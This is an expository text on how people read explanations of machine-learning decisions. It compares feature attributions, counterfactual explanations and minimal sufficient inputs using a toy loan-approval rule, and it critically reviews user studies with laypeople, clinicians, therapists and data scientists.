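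Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that refuses a credit application must give specific reasons. It can't just cite an internal policy or a failure to reach the qualifying score. In its official interpretation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau requires lenders to give the principal reasons. It sets no fixed number but advises against listing more than four.

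The CFPB amended Regulation B twice in 2026. One rule, effective July 21, concerns the discouragement of applicants, special lending programmes and disparate impact (policies that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group). The other, effective June 30, concerns data on small-business lending. The duty to give a statement of reasons isn't mentioned in either rule's summary, so it appears to be unchanged. The National Consumer Law Center argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the July rule badly weakens enforcement against discrimination. If so, applicants lose a protection that the statement of reasons can't replace, because a short list of reasons can easily omit a protected feature.

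A list of principal reasons looks like a feature attribution from which the lender has kept only the largest unfavourable shares. For the refused applicant, it would read "no guarantor, no clean credit record". Her minimal sufficient input contains the same two facts, but it shows that they guarantee the refusal whatever her income is, while the list shows only that they counted most. She doesn't learn from either explanation that one change would have been enough to avoid the refusal.

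### Four outcomes

Researchers judge explanations by at least four outcomes, which don't always go together:

- Satisfaction is how good people find the explanation, usually on a rating scale.
- Simulatability is how well a person can predict the model's output on a new input.
- Decision accuracy is how often the person is right about the matter itself, such as whether a loan deserves approval.
- Reliance is how often the person follows the model's output, whether it is right or wrong.

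The loan rule has only eight rows, so simulatability is easy to picture. Someone who knows that having neither a clean record nor a guarantor ensures refusal can fill in two rows, (0,0,0) and (1,0,0). Someone who knows the two nearest approved inputs and the applicant's own refusal can fill in three, or six if they also know the guarantees of the two conjunctive counterfactual explanations.

The exact attribution would be enough to work out the bank's decision on all eight applicants. Of the 128 possible yes-or-no rules that refuse this applicant, only the bank's own gives shares of +1/12, −7/24 and −5/12 with all eight applicants as references. But a reader would have to solve a set of equations to recover the rule, and nobody does that while looking at a bar chart. The amount of information in an explanation is therefore a poor guide to how much a reader will learn from it.

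In a yes-or-no decision, people benefit from following the model only when it is right. An explanation that makes them follow it more often, whether it is right or wrong, will therefore improve their decisions if the model is usually better than they are, and worsen them otherwise.

### Predicting the model's next output

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) reports an early experiment on simulatability that tested LIME, anchors, prototypes (which show a similar known case), examples that cross the decision boundary (a form of counterfactual explanation), and a combination of all four on the same tasks. The work is now dated, because the models were small neural networks and SHAP was not among the methods. Its design is still a good example of how to prevent people from getting the right answer for the wrong reason.

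The participants were 32 undergraduates. All had taken a course in computer science or statistics, so they had more relevant training than most loan applicants. One model judged whether an excerpt from a film review was positive, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. There were two kinds of test:

1. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new inputs. They went back to the same 16 examples, this time with explanations, and predicted the same outputs again.
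2. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, the model's prediction and an altered version of the input. They predicted the output for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

Hase and Bansal chose cases so that the model was wrong in half of them, so a participant who always gave the correct answer to the task would have matched the model only half the time. In the forward test, Hase and Bansal also kept the explained examples separate from the test inputs, because LIME's output practically reveals the prediction it explains.

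Without explanations, participants correctly predicted the model's decisions 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for incomes. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with explanations. The first two columns split the responses by type of data, and the last two split the same responses by type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
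|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Boundary-crossing examples | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The margins of error are large, about 8 to 13 points either way. Only LIME's gain on incomes (p = 0.014) and the prototypes' gain in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032) are statistically significant. Twenty comparisons would produce about one such result by chance, so even these two are weak evidence. No group went through the material a second time without explanations, so some of the gains may come from practice. The experiment could easily have missed an improvement of five points, so it doesn't show that the other explanations are useless.

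One of the failures shows that an anchor gives no information about inputs that don't contain it. The model had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the anchor was the single word "bittersweet". The altered sentence replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, so the anchor didn't apply to it. LIME did no better, because it gave small weights to all the changed words, although the changes made the prediction negative. After reading explanations of various kinds, participants got this case right in 7 of 13 responses.

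Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each explanation showed why the model had made its prediction. These ratings did not indicate whether participants would correctly predict the model's output for the altered input. Hase and Bansal estimate that an explanation rated 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for incomes, so a small relation is still possible. But LIME had the highest average rating for reviews, where it raised accuracy by only one point, and the combined explanations were among the best rated for incomes, where they hardly improved accuracy.

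### One alternative or a range of them

More recently, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, asked 236 online workers to estimate the prices of Dutch houses with the help of a random forest. Each person received either no explanation, SHAP scores, a single counterfactual explanation, or an interval counterfactual explanation. The single counterfactual showed changes to the house that would lower the model's estimate by €50,000. The interval version gave a lower and an upper limit for each feature instead of one value, so it described a set of houses.

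The experiment had three parts, which correspond to three of the four outcomes:

| Part | What participants did | Result compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 houses | Estimated the price after seeing the model's estimate and the explanation | Smaller errors with intervals only |
| 20 houses | Guessed both the price and the model's estimate, and saw the estimate and explanation only afterwards | No significant differences |
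| 30 houses | Chose whether to let the model estimate the price or do it themselves | More reliance with intervals only, and only when all the features were visible |

The experiment by Röber and colleagues supports the conclusion that interval explanations were better than no explanation in this task. It doesn't support their stronger conclusion that intervals are clearly superior, because they found no significant difference between any two kinds of explanation. In the first part, intervals reduced error by 0.16 standard deviations on a transformed scale, single counterfactuals by 0.12 and SHAP scores by 0.10. The reduction for intervals was statistically significant and the reduction for single counterfactuals narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.079), but the gap of 0.04 between them could easily be due to chance.

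The extra reliance probably helped the participants, who tended to make larger errors when they chose to estimate the price themselves. But the researchers didn't vary the quality of the model, so they can't tell whether intervals helped people recognize when to trust it. When three of the ten features were hidden, people in every group chose the model more than half the time, and the kind of explanation no longer made a significant difference.

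The second part is the most relevant to the applicant because it tested whether people had learned anything they could apply to a new case. No explanation helped them more than seeing the model's estimates alone. Similarly, in Alien Zoo, the closest alternatives helped players choose better diets but did not help them name the plants that mattered.

Intervals should help most when a feature is an amount, because an interval from £45,000 to £50,000 also covers the incomes in between. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value, so an interval adds nothing to "with a clean record". The result for houses may therefore not apply to the loan rule, since most of the houses' features were sizes, numbers and years.

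Earlier findings on single counterfactuals are mixed. Röber and colleagues cite Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), who studied categorical and continuous features, both among the studies in which counterfactual explanations improved people's understanding and among those that could not confirm an objective improvement. The result presumably depends on the outcome measured and on whether counterfactuals are compared with no explanation or with another kind.

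### Explanations that feel easy

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people with little experience of loan approval to act as lenders. After eight practice cases, each participant accepted or rejected eight loan applications. One group worked alone, and another saw a model's prediction, its confidence in that prediction and its overall accuracy. The other four groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation: three similar past applications, SHAP scores, an anchor, or three counterfactual explanations from DiCE.

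At the end, participants rated how easy their explanation was to understand. Counterfactual explanations were rated significantly lower than SHAP scores (p = 0.015). People who saw counterfactuals also found the prediction, confidence and accuracy figures harder to understand than people who saw those figures without any explanation. The experiment didn't test whether participants had actually understood the material. The format may explain part of the difference, because three altered applications with eleven features each are much more to read than one bar chart.

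The less popular explanations seem to have been at least as useful. Counterfactuals raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.39, and SHAP scores raised them by 0.34. These increases would turn a 50% chance of being right into about 60% and 58%, respectively. Neither result met the threshold of p < 0.01 that Cau and Spano had set in advance to allow for multiple tests. They say the lack of a clear benefit from feature-based explanations is in line with earlier studies, including one by Celar and Byrne (2023).

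A later exploratory analysis separated cases in which the model was right from those in which it was wrong. For counterfactual explanations, it gave a main effect of +0.87 on the log-odds of a correct decision and an adjustment of −0.84 for correct predictions. Cau and Spano suggest that counterfactuals may sometimes confuse people when the model is right. But if the main effect refers to wrong predictions, as the form of the adjustment suggests, the two numbers almost cancel for correct ones. Counterfactuals would then have made little difference when the model was right and helped when it was wrong. Each group had only about 48 people, however, and nobody had predicted this effect.

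The model's stated confidence had a much clearer influence. Participants read that the model's accuracy was 83%, but the researchers deliberately included many errors, so it was right on only five of the eight applications. On the two applications where it was wrong but confident, people followed it 73% and 85% of the time. Across all eight, people who saw the model's predictions were right about 52% of the time, while always following the model would have made them right 62.5% of the time. They did worse because they followed confident errors and often rejected correct predictions that came with low confidence.

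These results don't transfer directly to the refused applicant, who can't choose whether to follow the bank's model. She wants to know whether to complain and what to change. How often people agree with a prediction, or how accurately they make lending decisions, doesn't show whether an explanation would help her find out.

### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

How much people already know about a subject may matter more than the kind of explanation they get. In *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker*, Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021) showed 750 healthy people a video of a chatbot diagnosing either migraine, which most people have heard of, or temporal arteritis, which is much less familiar. The chatbot gave a counterfactual explanation, a list of the symptoms that had influenced the diagnosis, an appeal to other people's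 experience, or no explanation.

For migraine, the kind of explanation made no detectable difference to trust (p = 0.65). For temporal arteritis, the differences were larger but still uncertain (p = 0.09). Woodcock and colleagues conclude that the kind of explanation significantly affects trust when people need more information, but that conclusion is too strong for this result. There is better evidence that the disease itself affected trust. For example, with the list of influential symptoms, trust differed significantly between the two diseases (p = 0.001).

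This study measured trust with a questionnaire after participants watched a video, so its measure is closer to satisfaction than to reliance. The study still suggests a problem for tests with invented or specialist tasks, because most applicants already have ideas about why banks refuse people and may judge an explanation by whether it fits those ideas. Someone who expects a bank to consider income could accept a chart that assigns a share to income without asking whether income affected her refusal.

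### How the applicant can misread each answer

The experiments above didn't measure how often people draw particular wrong conclusions. The loan rule makes the mistakes below possible, and a lender could check for them before sending its letters.

One mistake is to treat an attribution as advice. The applicant's shares add up to −15/24, with −7/24 for the missing record and −10/24 for the missing guarantor. If she reads them like points on a scorecard, she will think that a clean record would cover 47% of the shortfall and a guarantor 67%, and conclude that she needs both, although either is enough. She might also think that the guarantor is the better option because its share is larger. The guarantor is the better option if she may lose her income, but not because of the size of its share.

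A minimal sufficient input can mislead someone who tries to remove the stated reason. Take an applicant with no income, no clean record and no guarantor, at (0,0,0). The bank can truthfully tell him that lacking a clean record and a guarantor is enough for a refusal. He clears his record, but the bank refuses him again because lacking an income and a guarantor is also enough, a second minimal sufficient input that the bank hadn't mentioned. Removing one sufficient reason leads to approval only if no other remains. A US list of principal reasons can cause the same disappointment.

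An applicant may take a counterfactual explanation as a promise. "With a clean record, you would have got the loan" does not cover a decision made after the bank retrains its model or she loses her income. The bank could prevent much of this misunderstanding by stating in its letter which of her circumstances must stay the same, what date the statement applies to, and whether it will honour the statement. If the letter mentions only one alternative, she may also assume that it is the only one. An applicant told only that a guarantor would have changed the decision could spend months looking for one when correcting an error in her credit record would have been enough.

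Readers may not notice these mistakes, because a wrong interpretation can feel clear. Cau and Spano cite a 2025 study by Xuan and colleagues in which the explanations that people found easier to understand were also more misleading. They also cite Chromik and colleagues (2021) on the illusion of explanatory depth, which is people's tendency to believe they understand something until they have to explain it. Attributions seem especially likely to produce this illusion, because it is easy to see which bar is longest.

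A lender that wants to know whether its letters work should therefore ask readers what the bank would decide in a few altered cases. For this applicant, three cases would be enough to reveal most of the mistakes. The bank would approve her if she had a clean record and her present income, refuse her if she had a clean record but not that income, and approve her if she had a guarantor but not that income.

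## How domain experts and model builders read the same explanations

The refused applicant sees one explanation of one decision, while the bank's loan officers and the developers of its model see many and know things she doesn't. A loan officer knows who ought to get a loan, and a developer knows how the model and the explanation software work, so each can check things that the other can't.

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) builds on a distinction between the model's decision boundary and the task's. The model's boundary separates cases that the model decides differently, and the task's separates cases that deserve different decisions. Feature scores help people understand only the model's boundary, so readers have to compare it with what they already know about the task to find an error.

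Suppose the bank trains a model on past loans, and the model learns to approve everybody with a guarantor and nobody else. It agrees with the bank's rule on seven of the eight possible applicants. Its only mistake is to refuse people with a steady income and a clean record but no guarantor (1,1,0). The rule and the model both refuse the applicant at (1,0,0), but the explanations differ:

| Explanation | Bank's rule | Guarantor-only model |
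|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient input | no clean record, no guarantor | no guarantor |
| Shares of income, record and guarantor | +1/12, −7/24, −5/12 | 0, 0, −1/2 |
| Nearest approved alternatives | a clean record; a guarantor | a guarantor |

A loan officer who reads that the lack of a guarantor is enough for a refusal should object immediately, because the bank also lends to people with an income and a clean record. The officer should be just as suspicious of the zero share for the applicant's record. A developer who doesn't know the lending policy has no reason to find either result odd. Even the officer might not notice a problem from a single counterfactual explanation, since a program that returns only one alternative could return "with a guarantor" in both cases.

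The officer's knowledge helps less with interpreting the shares under the bank's own rule. The officer could mistake the +1/12 for income for a fault in the model, but a developer should know that it comes from comparing the applicant with all eight possible applicants. The developer can also check whether the shares change with another reference or another random sample.

Domain knowledge can even lead an expert to reject a good model. A doctor might reject the earlier temperature model because a large share of the attribution goes to a sensor that records only electrical noise. An engineer is more likely to realize that the model subtracts the noise.

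### Therapists and students judging stroke exercises

Few experiments give experts and laypeople the same explanations. *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023) reports one, with seven therapists who averaged almost 13 years in stroke rehabilitation and ten students with no such experience. The participants watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. They judged how fully each patient completed the movement and whether the patient compensated with other joints, for example by leaning the trunk. They gave an initial judgment, saw a small neural network's output with an explanation, and then gave a final judgment.

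In one condition, participants saw a chart that compared the patient's affected and unaffected sides on the three features with the highest SHAP scores. The other condition added three counterfactual explanations from DiCE, written as text. The experiment therefore tests what counterfactuals add to feature highlights, not how well they work alone. Each participant made eight judgments per condition, and Lee and Chew chose the cases so that the network was right on three and wrong on five.

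When the network was wrong, both groups did worse after seeing its output than they had on their own. The table shows how far their F1 scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 is a measure of accuracy that counts both missed cases and false alarms.

| Group | Feature highlights only | Counterfactuals added |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | 8.6 | 2.8 |
| Students | 18.0 | 14.0 |

The therapists resisted wrong outputs better than the students did, and the counterfactuals seem to have helped both groups a little. Lee and Chew also found that, with counterfactuals, therapists agreed with the network's wrong outputs 11 fewer times and students 28 fewer times. Everyone saw five wrong outputs per condition, so the rates of agreement fell by 31 and 56 percentage points, respectively.

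But agreement with right outputs fell too, by 29 points for therapists and 13 for students. The therapists became about equally sceptical of right and wrong outputs, so there is little evidence that counterfactuals helped them tell the two apart. The paper's main result, reported as a 21% reduction in over-reliance, is the net gain in right decisions, 29 out of 136.

General scepticism helps when a model is wrong five times out of eight. If the network had been right 80% of the time and the therapists' agreement had fallen by the same amounts, they would have made about 17 fewer right decisions in every 100 because of the counterfactuals. The network normally performed much better than it did in this test, with F1 scores of 93 for the range of movement and 79 for compensation.

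This also makes the trust ratings hard to interpret. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' trust averaged 74 with highlights alone and 45 with counterfactuals added. Lee and Chew regard 45 as more realistic because the network was right on only 37.5% of the selected cases, but 74 better matches its usual performance.

The students' agreement with wrong outputs differed by 56 points between the two conditions, but the fall in their F1 score differed by only four. The most likely reason is that their own first judgments were much better in the counterfactual condition, perhaps because its videos were easier. The fall in F1 is a safer measure than the agreement counts because it compares the students' final judgments with their own first ones. By that measure, the benefit of counterfactuals was modest, and it is uncertain because the study had 17 participants and one exercise.

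With counterfactuals, therapists needed 70 seconds per judgment instead of 49, and students needed 80 instead of 63. Both groups found the system more useful and easier to use with highlights alone. One therapist called the chart "faster to read and process information". A chart of the counterfactuals might have narrowed the gap.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, varied the task instead of recruiting experts, which allowed a much larger sample. They asked 782 people to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and 561 people to predict whether the main trees in an area were spruce or fir. In a pilot, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about trees. Each person judged 32 cases, first alone and then with a model's prediction. Some saw no explanation, and the rest saw one of four kinds: feature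 importance, feature contributions, similar known cases or counterfactual explanations.

The effects of the explanations differed greatly between the two tasks, so a result from one subject may not hold for another. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as one in which contrastive explanations failed to align people's trust with the model's reliability. According to Chen and colleagues, Wang and Yin found that feature scores supported appropriate reliance better than similar cases did. Chen and colleagues also list the experiment among those in which feature scores led people to follow wrong predictions more often than the predictions alone did. Feature scores may therefore have worked better than similar cases and still done some harm.

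Wang and Yin compared tasks on a more familiar and a less familiar subject, rather than comparing professionals such as judges and foresters. Familiarity is a poor substitute for professional knowledge, because most people have beliefs about crime and those beliefs can be wrong. The two tasks also differed in their data and probably in their difficulty, and either could account for some of the difference in results.

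Chen and colleagues describe a study by Cheng and Chouldechova of child welfare caseworkers who used an algorithm's risk scores at work. Less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely, while senior workers tended to investigate further on their own. This fits the therapists' greater resistance to wrong outputs, but the study concerns how experts use a score and doesn't show whether an explanation would have helped them.

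### What clinicians say they want

For *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands with two to 30 years of experience in fields such as surgery, radiology and general practice. Each received an information sheet that explained the same toy example in three ways: a bar chart of SHAP scores, a counterfactual explanation, and a model made of short, weighted rules.

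Most of them preferred the feature scores, which they could take in at a glance. But this simplicity made some of them suspicious. One asked whether the matter was really that simple, and another found such a simple account of a complex decision almost "not believable". Two of the ten who discussed the formats said they already knew feature scores, which may have influenced their preference.

The clinicians thought that counterfactual explanations took longer to understand but gave more insight, because they show the effect of a change. They also worried that a change that alters the model's prediction won't necessarily alter the patient's health. One clinician felt that a counterfactual described a different patient, and wondered why the program had picked this one out of endless others. Researchers who work on distance measures face the same question, and saying that the program picked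 the closest one is a poor answer if the measure has no medical meaning.

The rules resembled the way clinicians make decisions and gave them something concrete to rely on. As one of them said, a two-year-old will never have breast cancer. But some thought a long list of rules would be too complicated to use on the spot. They considered rules more suitable for research into how patients' characteristics relate to their illnesses.

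These rules were the nearest thing in the interviews to minimal sufficient inputs, but no single rule guarantees the prediction, because the model combines several weighted rules and the others can outweigh it. The remark about the two-year-old is closer to a minimal sufficient input, since the child's age is enough to decide the case whatever else is in the record. The clinicians might have responded differently to one short set of facts that guarantees the prediction.

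They also wanted information that none of the three explanations contains. They wanted to know how certain each prediction was, and about half brought up the model's background, such as its training data or validation, without being asked. Röber and colleagues report that practitioners whom Naiseh and colleagues interviewed in 2023 had similar interests and wanted more guidance on interpreting the explanations.

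The interviews help identify what worries clinicians, but they lasted only about half an hour each and didn't test anyone's decisions. People already interested in AI were also more likely to take part. People's opinions of an explanation are also an unreliable guide to whether it helps them. Lee and Chew's participants rated the system with feature highlights alone as more useful, although wrong outputs did them more harm when they used it.

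### Why model builders misread explanations too

Kaur and colleagues found in 2020 that data scientists misread SHAP plots and trusted them too much. Röber and colleagues call it alarming that even this group tends to rely too heavily on a system that comes with explanations. A developer using software can mistake a positive share for advice as easily as an applicant reading a letter can, and may be less likely to ask which reference a chart uses if the chart looks polished.

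Chen and colleagues' own experiment gives some later evidence about people with technical training, though it isn't a replication. Of the 26 participants, 42% called themselves experts in machine learning and another 31% had often used its tools. The participants thought aloud while predicting people's incomes from a table of facts and classifying short biographies. Feature scores didn't make them more accurate than they were without the model, and made them rely more on the model's wrong predictions.

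Another explanation showed two similar training cases, each with the model's prediction and the correct answer. It reduced over-reliance, and people using it did better than they or the model did alone. One possible reason is that the correct answers show where the model fails, which feature scores can't do.

Participants' technical background had no significant effect, although a sample of 26 could easily miss one. Their comments suggest why their background might matter little. Some overrode the model because they had a strong opinion about the answer, and others because they thought the features in the explanation were poor evidence. Both reasons depend on knowing something about incomes or biographies. A third reason was that the model seemed likely to fail on this sort of case, and knowledge of machine learning is more useful for judging that.

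In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) compared people with and without an AI background. They asked participants about their background and also gave them a short knowledge test. The 96 students taking an AI course averaged 4.7 out of 5, and the 53 online workers averaged 0.9.

Both groups watched three robots cross a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots moved identically, but one gave reasons for its moves in words, one only announced them, and one displayed unlabelled numbers. The numbers were Q-values, estimates of the future reward each possible move would bring. They show which move the robot rates highest, but not why.

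Both groups ranked the robot that gave reasons highest overall. Compared with the online workers, the students had about twice the odds of ranking the robot with numbers higher, and about half the odds of ranking the one that announced its moves higher. The students rated the robot with numbers as more intelligent than the announcing robot, although they found it harder to understand. Some students believed the numbers would help them find faults, even though few could say what the numbers meant. Some online workers were also impressed by the numbers, and one considered the robot intelligent because its output was incomprehensible.

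None of these displays is one of the three explanations of the loan decision, and the groups may have differed in more than their knowledge of AI, since one group were students and the other were paid online workers. The result is still a reason for caution with attributions, because a developer who assumes that numbers are informative may see "income: +0.083" and not ask what the 0.083 measures.

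Some more recent work is about explanations that language models write. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that such text encourages people to defer to a system, and cite evidence that an apparent explanation can increase trust even when its content is random. In a study of medical diagnosis that DHInsights reports, a wrong answer lowered laypeople's accuracy by 14.6% on its own and by 21.1% with a written explanation. Neither source compares attributions with counterfactual explanations or minimal sufficient inputs.

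### What engineers can use each explanation for

An engineer usually wants to find faults in the whole model, and an explanation of one decision is only one sample of the model's behavior. The guarantor-only model is an example of what each kind of explanation can contribute to finding those faults.

Feature shares are good for scanning many cases. Under the bank's rule, the shares across all eight applicants have an average size of 1/8 for income, 1/8 for the record and 3/8 for the guarantor. For the guarantor-only model, the averages are 0, 0 and 1/2, so a single chart shows that the model ignores two of the three features. With TreeSHAP, an engineer can produce the same chart for thousands of real applicants.

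However, averages can hide a fault that affects only a few cases. The earlier model follows the bank's rule, except that it also lends to people with no income, no clean record and no guarantor. Its average shares are 1/8 for income, 1/8 for a clean record and 1/4 for a guarantor. The guarantor still has the largest share and the other two features still tie, so the fault isn't visible in the averages.

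A search for alternatives reveals that fault when it removes the refused applicant's income. The engineer can also use the search to check whether the guarantor-only model ever approves anyone without a guarantor, by fixing that feature at "no" and searching for an approval. The search returns the applicant with an income and a clean record under the bank's rule, but it finds no approval under the guarantor-only model, and a solver can prove that none exists.

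Minimal sufficient inputs are best suited to exposing shortcuts. For the guarantor-only model, every decision has the same one-feature explanation, whether or not the applicant has a guarantor. A large attribution share would show only that this feature matters strongly, whereas the sufficient set shows that changing the other features cannot change the decision. Carter and colleagues' image classifiers had a comparable weakness, since they still made high-confidence predictions from only scattered pixels. But those pixels were guaranteed to be sufficient only under one way of masking the others.

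An engineer also has to recognize the result as a fault. This takes no special knowledge when a model identifies ships by their harbours, but if the model judges loans or stroke exercises, the engineer may have to show the explanation to a loan officer or a therapist. The engineer should first check that the explanation describes the model correctly, because the officer or therapist probably can't.

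Few experiments have tested how well any of this works with minimal sufficient inputs. Feature importance dominates the list of decision-making experiments in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), and Chen and colleagues cite a survey that found only a few studies of rules or counterfactual explanations. Experiments by Hase and Bansal and by Cau and Spano included anchors, the probabilistic version of minimal sufficient inputs, but the participants were undergraduates and people with little experience of lending. None of the comparisons of experts described here included a set of features with a proven guarantee. The case for giving such sets to engineers therefore rests mainly on faults found by researchers who were using their own methods and already knew how to read the results.
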